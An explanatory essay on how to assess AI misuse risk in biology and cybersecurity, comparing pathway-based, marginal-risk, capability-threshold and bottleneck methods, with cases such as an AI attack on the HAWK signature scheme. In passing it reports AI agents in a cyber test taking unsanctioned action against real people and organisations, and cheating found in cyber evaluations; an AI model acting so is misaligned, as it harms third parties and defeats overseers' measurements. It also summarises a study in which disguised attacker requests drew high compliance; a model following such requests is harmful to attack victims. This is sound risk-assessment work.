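A model can do well at one step of a task and still fail to complete the whole, even when all the work takes place on a computer. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

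The best objection is that a step may block one actor and not another. According to Sørensen, the 2026 assessment of man-made biological threats by Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness found that AI gives a limited advantage to people without a professional background but a significant one to competent actors, especially in developing new weapons. Sørensen argues that the obstacle depends on what the actor already has. Someone with a laboratory, staff and training has already passed the step that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, and a model may be able to help with their next obstacle.

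Peppin and colleagues offer as reassurance estimates that "only" 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The Danish centre is concerned by a similar figure, up to 30,000 and growing, for people whose doctorates in virology qualify them for advanced work with viruses. Almost none of these people want to hurt anyone, but if one in 100,000 of them made an attempt in a given year (an invented rate), there would be an attempt about every three years. This may be why the centre concludes that the risk depends increasingly on intention and less on technical limits.

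The Danish finding is consistent with the pathway view, which already defines a feasible step as one that a given actor can carry out, but it means that testing novices is not enough. Peppin and colleagues point out that if only states and sophisticated users can exploit a biological design tool, there are fewer people to watch. There are also fewer attempts, but attempts by these actors are the most likely to succeed and could do the most damage, so the total risk may not be lower.

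### Finding out which steps block

To know whether a step in an attack would stop attackers, an assessor needs to know what they can already do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They designed it for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It aims to estimate marginal risk, the risk these models add compared with existing technology or closed models. They applied it to two kinds of misuse.

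| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools to find flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
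| 3. Describe the existing defences | Organisations use layers of protection, search for flaws themselves and pay others to report them | Online platforms take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Open models have produced vast numbers of images, including of specific people, with documented harm |
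| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, though platforms can act against the images |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access, and improving models don't dramatically change the balance | People will go on misusing models already released, perhaps on smaller platforms |

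They judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. Someone who wants to make a sexual image of an acquaintance needs no laboratory or team, and an open model supplies the skill that Photoshop used to require. Following a pathway to its end can therefore raise a risk estimate as well as lower it.

Marginal risk and completeness are different tests. A criminal may be able to complete every step of a scam with a model's help, but the model adds little risk if they could already do so without it. An assessor who counts only complete pathways still has to ask how much the model helped complete them.

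Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies couldn't show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk, but the researchers stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong.

The low rating for software flaws has held up fairly well so far. VulnCheck estimated in July 2026 that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, although attackers now exploit new flaws sooner. The rating depended on the assumption in the last row of the table, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the 2024 paper, now accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

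### From a test score to an estimate of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the most direct attack on treating test scores as evidence of risk. The two researchers, then at the technology company Cisco, divide risk assessment into three parts:

- Hazard identification: finding a specific way in which someone could misuse a model.
- Frequency analysis: estimating how often people will do it.
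- Consequence analysis: estimating how much harm will result.

Researchers identify a hazard when they choose an ability to test. The test score provides part of the frequency analysis, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise and helps them get past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers. Capability measurements alone, they write, "cannot tell you about the risks they pose".

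To show the difference this makes, the researchers wrote 100 technical requests that an attacker might put to a chatbot during a job, worded so that the purpose wasn't obvious. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on these requests. The models complied with at least 90% of them and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. When the researchers made the malicious purpose explicit, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%.

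Despite these figures, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. A chatbot of this kind made attackers somewhat faster without greatly reducing their costs or letting them attack on a much larger scale. A complete novice still couldn't carry out an attack from beginning to end, and the techniques were not new.

They also said they would worry more about, for example, a freely downloadable model without safety training that answered far more of the requests correctly. Models have advanced so far since those three that somebody would need to repeat the assessment before relying on its conclusion. The method also leaves much to judgement. It has no rule for combining the factors, so another assessor could agree on each one and still call the risk high.

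### Two precedents as they stood in early 2025

Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their case with two examples of impressive abilities that had not led to much harm. The first is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Several studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly stable.

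Attacks did not visibly jump when good writing became almost free, but they fell when free domain names disappeared. This looks like what one would expect if writing the email was never the bottleneck. The researchers add that the studies may have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincingly would not help those scammers.

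The evidence is limited because it consists of counts of attacks and complaints. Criminals could fool more people with the same number of emails, or choose richer targets, without changing the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, in which case the increase would come later.

Their second precedent is the adversarial example, an image altered mathematically so that a computer misidentifies it. One paper from 2013 had more than 18,000 citations by early 2025, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial examples in image classification. Researchers had shown that such attacks could in principle fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical version of the attack to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods,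 such as wearing a mask.

These people had no need for the sophisticated method, just as Schneier's attacker doesn't pick a lock while bribery is cheaper. The precedent is good evidence of what attackers preferred at the time, but it doesn't show that the sophisticated method would fail if someone blocked the simple ones. The researchers themselves note that the danger may grow as vision models gain more control over physical systems.

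Both precedents concern particular tools and reflect what was known in early 2025. They show that researchers can demonstrate an ability repeatedly without criminals adopting it, but they can't show how often this happens, because there are only two and they were chosen to make that point.

### Whether assessors can know enough

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. An ability that looks useless to attackers today could become practical after a change in technology or circumstances, so testing widely provides an early warning. They agree that their framework is incomplete and probably omits important factors, but they reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, especially if they also want to build defences.

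Kapoor and colleagues similarly concede that their procedure doesn't cover risks that nobody has any prior understanding of. The need to set priorities is a good reason to study some abilities before others, but not to record a risk of zero for the ones that come last.

Assessors can at least put their uncertainty into numbers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, converts the results of capability tests into estimates of how many people a lone attacker's epidemic would kill in an average year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, also each gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. GovAI says the work still needs better evidence and more expert discussion of its assumptions. Readers can dispute a particular assumption about a step more easily in this kind of exercise than in a bare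 judgement that the step "blocks".

### Where the money and the rules go

The last premise is that counting skill alone misdirects effort. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend a thorough risk assessment before anyone builds a test, and think tests should include costs. They cite a finding by METR, an AI evaluation group, that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. Cost data can make a danger look larger, since an attack that used to lose money might become profitable.

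Peppin and colleagues worry about rules that judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. Specialised biological models need much less computing power than general-purpose ones, so such rules could burden the wrong models. Sørensen thinks developers concentrate on novices partly because novices are easy to test. The resulting restrictions can also stop legitimate work. Sørensen says the genetic design program SpliceCraft can no longer use a frontier model.

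Kapoor and Narayanan take the argument furthest. They are known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", whose economic effects will arrive slowly because organisations need time to adopt it. They oppose restricting models to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Such a policy was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting models would delay access by months at most unless governments made the restrictions much harsher. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead focus on the later steps of the pathway, with measures that help whether or not an attacker uses AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals fix their software.

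The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but not of safety. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, and they admit that governments have been bad at funding this kind of defence. An assessor shouldn't treat a step as blocked if the only safeguard that would block it hasn't been funded.

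Even if they are right about where to spend money, assessors need not ignore raw capability. An assessor could record everything a model can do and still recommend DNA screening as the best response. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in model evaluation and safeguards as well as DNA screening and disease surveillance.

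### Counting for nothing or counting for less

All of these authors hold some form of the moderate version, and none defends the strict version outright. Peppin and colleagues come closest, writing that language models that lack specialised biological abilities and cannot affect other stages of the chain are unlikely to present a risk. But they end by saying that dismissing the possibility of AI increasing biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they want assessors to keep testing new models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda include test scores in the frequency analysis. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence of marginal risk and expect it to change as models improve. TAB holds that an assessment has to look beyond what AI can do and finds the evidence on biological weapons inconclusive, but it still recommends further precautions now. Meta's company policy is nearer the strict version, because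 it tests whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harm.

The strict and moderate versions differ in how sure the assessor is that a step blocks the pathway. In the earlier four-step pathway, the first, second and fourth steps have chances of success of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the third step is believed to be impossible, a strict assessor puts the chance of completing the pathway at zero. A moderate assessor might allow a 5% chance that this belief is wrong and the third step is no obstacle at all. The estimate is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.1%.

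Suppose a new model makes the other three steps certain to succeed. The moderate estimate rises to 5%, more than four times its previous value, while the strict estimate stays at zero. The strict assessor is right only if the third step is impossible for every actor and stays impossible for as long as people can use the model.

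## The case for counting raw capability as well

People who want to count raw capability as well think assessors can rarely be sure that a blocked step will stop everyone, now or later. They accept that an ability harms nobody on its own, but they would record it, and require safeguards above some level, before anyone has found a complete pathway.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, gave an early statement of this view. It proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. An assessor who follows this rule doesn't need to find an actual person with a motive.

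### Pathways that nobody has listed

An engineer assessing a power grid can map its generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this works poorly for general-purpose AI, because nobody can yet split a model into parts with known failure rates, and a model may find ways of doing things its designers never considered. Their method therefore starts from the model's abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces routes from there to harm. They also want assessors to leave an ample margin for unforeseen dangers.

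Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several abilities. They list nine worth testing, including hacking, deception and long-term planning. These nine can form 84 groups of three. Because each group could serve many purposes, a team is unlikely to trace every route through them, though it can test the nine abilities themselves.

Testing a model's abilities also provides some information about the pathways an assessor misses. Suppose an assessor lists ten pathways and correctly finds them all blocked, but overlooks another 20, each with a 2% chance of being open. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A more capable model that doubled each chance to 4% would raise the overall chance to about 56%. All ten listed pathways might still be blocked, so the assessor would notice the change only by looking at the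 model's abilities.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply real ones for pathways nobody has thought of. If each pathway had a 0.1% chance of being open, the total would be only about 2%. The argument is a good reason not to write down zero, but an assessor can't use it to work out what figure to write instead.

Harm sometimes comes from sources that assessors hadn't considered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An assessment that listed only human attackers would have missed this. Still, Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that tests could cause harm, so the general danger was foreseeable.

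### Why a test score is often a lower bound

Shevlane and colleagues use GPT-3, an early language model, to show how testers can miss an ability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

The performance of agents, which work through a task by themselves using tools, also depends on how much computing they can use. Testers usually cap this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were ones they could solve with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. A run at the full budget cost about $10 on average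 and always less than $60, so an ordinary criminal could afford the extra ability too.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a developer required safeguards at a 20% success rate, this model would be well below the threshold when tested with 2 million tokens and well above it with 50 million.

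A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. Over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so tests with small budgets understated both the models' capability and how fast it was improving.

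*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found across seven benchmarks that larger computing budgets than usual helped much more with cyber tasks and mathematics than with health questions. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Many steps in biology can only be checked in a laboratory, so the lower-bound argument is probably weaker there than for computer attacks. METR (2026) sensibly concludes from the same pattern that testers can report a plain score if more spending barely changes it, but otherwise need a measure that takes spending into account.

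Results also depend on prompting. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to try to improve on the best attacks against AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. In the first runs the model gave up, reporting that there was nothing easy to find, and testers who stopped there would have recorded a failure. A researcher then wrote to the model that models tend not to try such problems because they think them impossible. After that message and a few more telling it to aim higher, the model found an attack on a shortened version of AES that Anthropic puts at 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The project used a billion output tokens and cost about $100,000.

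Scores can also be too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model succeeded without cheating. Even then, a particular attacker might achieve less with the model than it achieved in the evaluation.

### Missing skills from other sources

An attacker doesn't need one model that can do everything. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an attacker can supply a missing ability themselves, hire people who have it, or get it from another AI system. That system might not exist yet when the assessor tests the original model.

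Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how an assessor could account for abilities that matter only in combination. A given threat can usually be carried out with any of several combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination, the same structure of OR and AND nodes as in an attack tree. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. The ability to write targeted phishing messages is irrelevant to that threat by itself, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and moving between machines. An assessor who had stopped measuring phishing because it posed no risk by itself would be slow to notice that change.

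Freely available models may soon gain a skill they now lack. AISI found that two recent open models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### When a blocked step opens

A correct judgement that a step is blocked can also go out of date. After release, the developer may update the model or connect it to new tools, and falling prices make large token budgets affordable to more people. Users can undo safeguards. For open protein models, AISI tested filtering dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked, but its effect might not last if a user trained the model further.

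*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an August 2026 essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applies this reasoning to biology. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests of skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores on the index have risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones because they refuse risky requests.

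SecureBio accepts that biological harm requires physical work, so it doubts that any single clear line will mark when models become dangerous. It wants governments to arrange independent testing, standard tests and access rules before a model does something alarming, so that they don't have to improvise.

A reader commenting on the essay asked how to prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at tests, which the essay doesn't settle. SecureBio wants evaluators to distinguish marginal assistance from dangerous uplift, but the index alone isn't enough to do that. The rising index is stronger evidence that governments should prepare than that a particular model is dangerous.

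### HAWK, a scheme that nobody used

Cryptographers routinely act on incomplete attacks. In 2005 researchers announced a better attack on SHA-1, a widely used method of making short fingerprints of data. Schneier on Security's *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (2005) judged that the electronic world was no less secure than before, since nobody would be breaking digital signatures soon. But it cited an old saying from the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and urged everyone to move to the alternatives.

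Cryptographers were even stricter with HAWK in 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is authentic, and it was designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes of this kind in 2022 and had narrowed the field to nine, including HAWK, by May 2026. NIST praised HAWK's performance but asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind it, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026).

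A HAWK private key consists of short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points that has more than a thousand dimensions in the versions meant for real use. The public key describes the lattice's geometry without revealing those vectors, and finding them should take an impossibly long search. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker replace this search with a problem at most half the size. That would halve the scheme's bits of security, each of which doubles the attacker's work. But one step of this attack pathway was blocked, because they had no way to find such a symmetry from the public key. They wrote that their result did not affect the security of HAWK, which Pulles had helped design.

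About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview found a way past it. The Anthropic researcher running the project was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another worked out how to use it. Discovering and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

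*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that the hidden symmetry corresponds to the shortest vector in a second lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two full-size versions, the hardest part of the attack is now a search in 512/2 + 1 = 257 dimensions. The table gives the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key.

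| Version | Before | After | Can anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes, in a few hours on one server |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |

Anthropic describes this as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half, because the keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. The estimated exponents for the full-size versions fall by less, 28% and 37%. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 10 million years to perform 2¹⁰⁸ of them. An assessor who counted only complete pathways would have put the risk at zero, because an attacker couldn't break full-size HAWK and nobody was using it.

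Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, weeks before publishing it on 28 July. According to Saarinen's timeline, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn.

HAWK is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because the designers could have repaired it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that doubling the key size would in theory restore the lost security, but would sacrifice the efficiency that was the whole reason for having HAWK. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that the designers gave much the same reason for withdrawing it. The partial attack mattered because it removed HAWK's advantage over its rivals, not because it put anybody in danger.

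Cryptographers don't act on every claimed attack, either. In June 2026, another team published a method that would break HAWK quickly, even with large keys, if several unproven assumptions held, but HAWK stayed in the competition. Saarinen used AI models to implement much of the method, and it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. One of the assumptions was wrong. Anthropic's attack was also incomplete, but anyone could check it by running the code on HAWK-256.

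### Why a regulator may not be able to do the same

Dropping HAWK caused very little disruption because NIST had eight other candidates and had said that any scheme it chose would add to existing signature standards. No company had to replace any software. According to NIST slides reproduced in PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), a new lattice scheme would have to significantly outperform the existing ones or offer substantial extra security, so a modest loss of efficiency could be enough to rule HAWK out. NIST was also looking for weaknesses, and in December 2025 it was still encouraging people to try to break the candidates (Liu, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025).

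Restricting general-purpose AI would affect many people who already use it. Honest people have no use for a weakness in a signature scheme, but the ability that exposed HAWK's weakness could help cryptographers find faults in other schemes before anyone relies on them. A regulator that kept that ability from everyone would keep it from defenders too. Regulators also have no equivalent of bits of security, so they can't say how much a new model has reduced the safety margin.

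Cryptographers are more lenient about partial attacks when an algorithm is expensive to replace. Claude's attack on AES works against 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Cryptographers count it as a modest advance, and nobody has to stop using AES. SHA-1 was also in wide use, but its security margin was shrinking and alternatives existed. In 2005, an executive at the encryption company PGP summed up the advice as "walk, but not run, to the fire exits". In all these cases, cryptographers recorded the partial attack, then chose a response based on the remaining margin and the cost of switching. A regulator could similarly record all raw capability but restrict a model only when the danger justified the restriction.

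### Whether search engines and textbooks would count

The main objection to counting raw capability is that, if no pathway is required, everything counts. An attacker could find useful information with a search engine and learn necessary skills from a textbook. Shevlane and colleagues faced this problem when they drew up their list of nine abilities, and they left out generally useful ones such as browsing the internet and understanding text, "despite their potential relevance".

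Supporters reply that thresholds cover only particular tasks that experts tie to severe harm, not everything an attacker might find useful. In Irregular's method, for example, analysts decide which threats matter and what level of ability each requires before they compare a model's scores with those levels. Search engines and textbooks leave the reader to carry out the tasks, and they add no marginal risk because attackers already have them.

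This deals with the two examples, but it still relies on pathways. Experts who tie a task to severe harm must have a credible pathway from one to the other in mind, even if it isn't complete. If they can't list every pathway, they can't be sure of listing every dangerous task. A list of tasks has the advantage that one skill can serve many pathways, including some that nobody has thought of, but it will still omit any skill that matters only in a pathway the experts have missed.

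Assessors also have to decide what skills and resources the attacker already has. Shevlane and colleagues' rule applies to abilities that would be sufficient for extreme harm, and a search engine plainly doesn't have those. But they also allow users to supply whatever the model lacks, and a trained specialist with a laboratory and a team may need so little help that a search engine would be enough. To exclude search engines from the rule, the assessor has to specify an actor and what that actor already has. Judging whether a step in a pathway is feasible requires the same details.

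The reply is least convincing for abilities that many people need for legitimate work and a few could misuse. One example is laboratory troubleshooting, which SecureBio includes in its index. Experts can agree that it has some relevance to biological weapons, but it is also part of ordinary work in biology. To decide whether a higher score on it should trigger safeguards, an assessor needs to know whether would-be attackers are failing because they lack it.

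## The case for measuring the steps that hold attackers back

People who take the intermediate position start with the steps where would-be attackers now fail. They would test a model on those steps and weigh its abilities by how much easier the model makes them, because improving the hardest step helped attackers most in the four-step pathway.

They would count that help even if another step still seems to stop every attacker, because assessors are seldom sure that it does. If attackers can get past that step after all, the model will already have made the rest of the attack easier.

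### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in how closely they follow an attack.

| Assessment | What testers do | What would clear the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare its scores with those of a model they have already assessed | It is less capable than a model judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards it will share | Standard tests have only an indirect connection to real harm |
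| Bottleneck | Test the particular skills that experts think attackers lack | It lacks a skill that attackers need, so the obstacle would remain even if anyone could use the model | Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle |
| Threat simulation | Have people, or the model alone, work through a long stretch of a simulated attack | It gives little or no help in realistic conditions | It is expensive, and the set-up removes some obstacles that real attackers face |

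A developer often starts with a relative assessment, which takes only days because most of it is automatic. That may be enough for a model well behind the frontier. The comparison becomes less reliable near a capability threshold, where a small gain on a standard test could reflect a large gain in a dangerous capability. The developer can then move on to a bottleneck assessment, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model gets past every obstacle experts have identified, the developer runs a threat simulation next. In practice, companies may run several kinds of assessment at once.

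For a bottleneck assessment, experts study past attempts and decide which missing skill or knowledge has held attackers back. Testers then set a threshold, often based on human performance. In biology, they might compare a novice using the model with someone with a doctorate in the subject. If the novice still does much worse on the key tasks, the testers conclude that the obstacle remains. Some developers run these tests on a version of the model that refuses less often, since attackers may find ways around refusals. The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for better prompting techniques that may appear in the months after a release.

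This pass mark assumes that people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk, which is doubtful when many people might try. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of completing a step from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The novice would still be far worse than an expert who succeeds half the time, but twenty times as many novices would complete the step.

The rule for clearing a model is also questionable. It lets a developer argue that the risk is low because the model lacks one necessary skill, even if it has overcome three obstacles out of four. That is close to the strict version of the pathway view. The Forum acknowledges that, under this rule, separate tests could clear two models with opposite weaknesses, even though an attacker could use them together. It would be better to record how far a model eases each obstacle, as well as whether any obstacle remains.

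A threat simulation doesn't require testers to guess correctly which steps matter. But the organisers give participants a goal, a workplace and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find, so a successful attempt may exaggerate the danger. If participants fail, that may only mean the study was too small to detect an effect. Because simulations are expensive, the Forum thinks it may be best to run them periodically, to gauge the risk from AI models in general, instead of for every release.

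### Where AI could cut an attacker's costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks, the stages that make attacks expensive. They think the main danger from AI in this area is that it could make those stages cheap. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, which keeps some attacks out of reach of all but well-funded groups. If AI did part of that work, more people could afford to attack, and existing attackers could do so more often.

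Their method borrows from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on other incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

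- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or service so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

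The researchers divided attacks into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to stealing or damaging its data. To find which stages required substantial resources, they used detailed reconstructions of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage took in historical cases. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the whole attack's resources.

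Suppose an attack takes a team 100 days: 5 to study the target, 55 to find a usable flaw and 40 to move through the network. A model that did all the studying would save only 5 days, and in 300 working days the team could still complete only three attacks. A model that cut the search for a flaw to 15 days would reduce the total to 60 days, so the team could complete five. Moving through the network would then take two-thirds of the remaining time, so testers should examine that step next.

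Some steps in an attack are slow and expensive but stop few attempts, because they almost always work for anyone with enough time and money. Making these steps faster or cheaper mainly increases the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance of success, because measuring the resources a step requires means converting between time, money and knowledge. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

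Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bottlenecks, using 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The model solved both of the very simple challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. Its success rate was 40% on skills for avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also concluded that other testers had focused on exploiting flaws and often overlooked skills such as evading detection, where AI showed more promise.

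These scores are now mostly of historical interest. The model dates from late 2024, and it could enter only 30 commands per challenge, a tight limit given how much later models gain from larger budgets. Even the ranking of skills is uncertain, because the lowest rate, 6.25%, could reflect one success in 16, and a second success would have doubled it. The 12,000 records are also biased, because what attackers ask AI to do depends on what it can do at the time.

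A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attacker saves. The researchers used the results to mark the stages where attacks might take less effort, but working out how much less requires measuring the time and expertise saved. The method should stay useful longer than the scores, since testers can repeat it with new models and update the basket as attacks change.

### From bottlenecks to an estimate of harm

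Murray and colleagues also estimate the harm itself. They use a six-step method to estimate the values in their risk formula. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

| Step | What the researchers did for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states |
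| 2. Break each scenario into parts | Separated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of passing each stage and the damage from a success |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Used past incidents and published data, and had an expert review each scenario |
| 4. Choose a measure of AI ability | Used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks |
| 5. Estimate how that ability changes each part | Asked nine human experts about one scenario, and had a language model play the experts for the rest |
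| 6. Combine the estimates | Ran a simulation that draws values from the ranges the experts gave |

To check step 3, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer on one occasion.

Step 5 is the hardest. The experts had to judge, for instance, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI model could do. They answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. Their scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers didn't ask about any stage that already succeeded at least 85%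 of the time without AI, because AI could improve it only slightly.

In step 6, a computer draws a value for each part of the scenario from one expert's ranges and combines the values, then repeats this many times with new draws and different experts. Multiplying the best guesses could give a very different answer. Suppose three quantities are each equally likely to be a tenth of their best guess, equal to it or ten times as large. On average, each is 3.7 times its best guess. If they are independent, their product is on average 3.7³, or about 51, times the product of the best guesses.

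For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate for amateur phishing rose the most, because the simulated experts thought models were already useful for personalising emails and researching targets. The estimates fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but the fall may also be partly an artefact of the method, because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which pulled the averages down.

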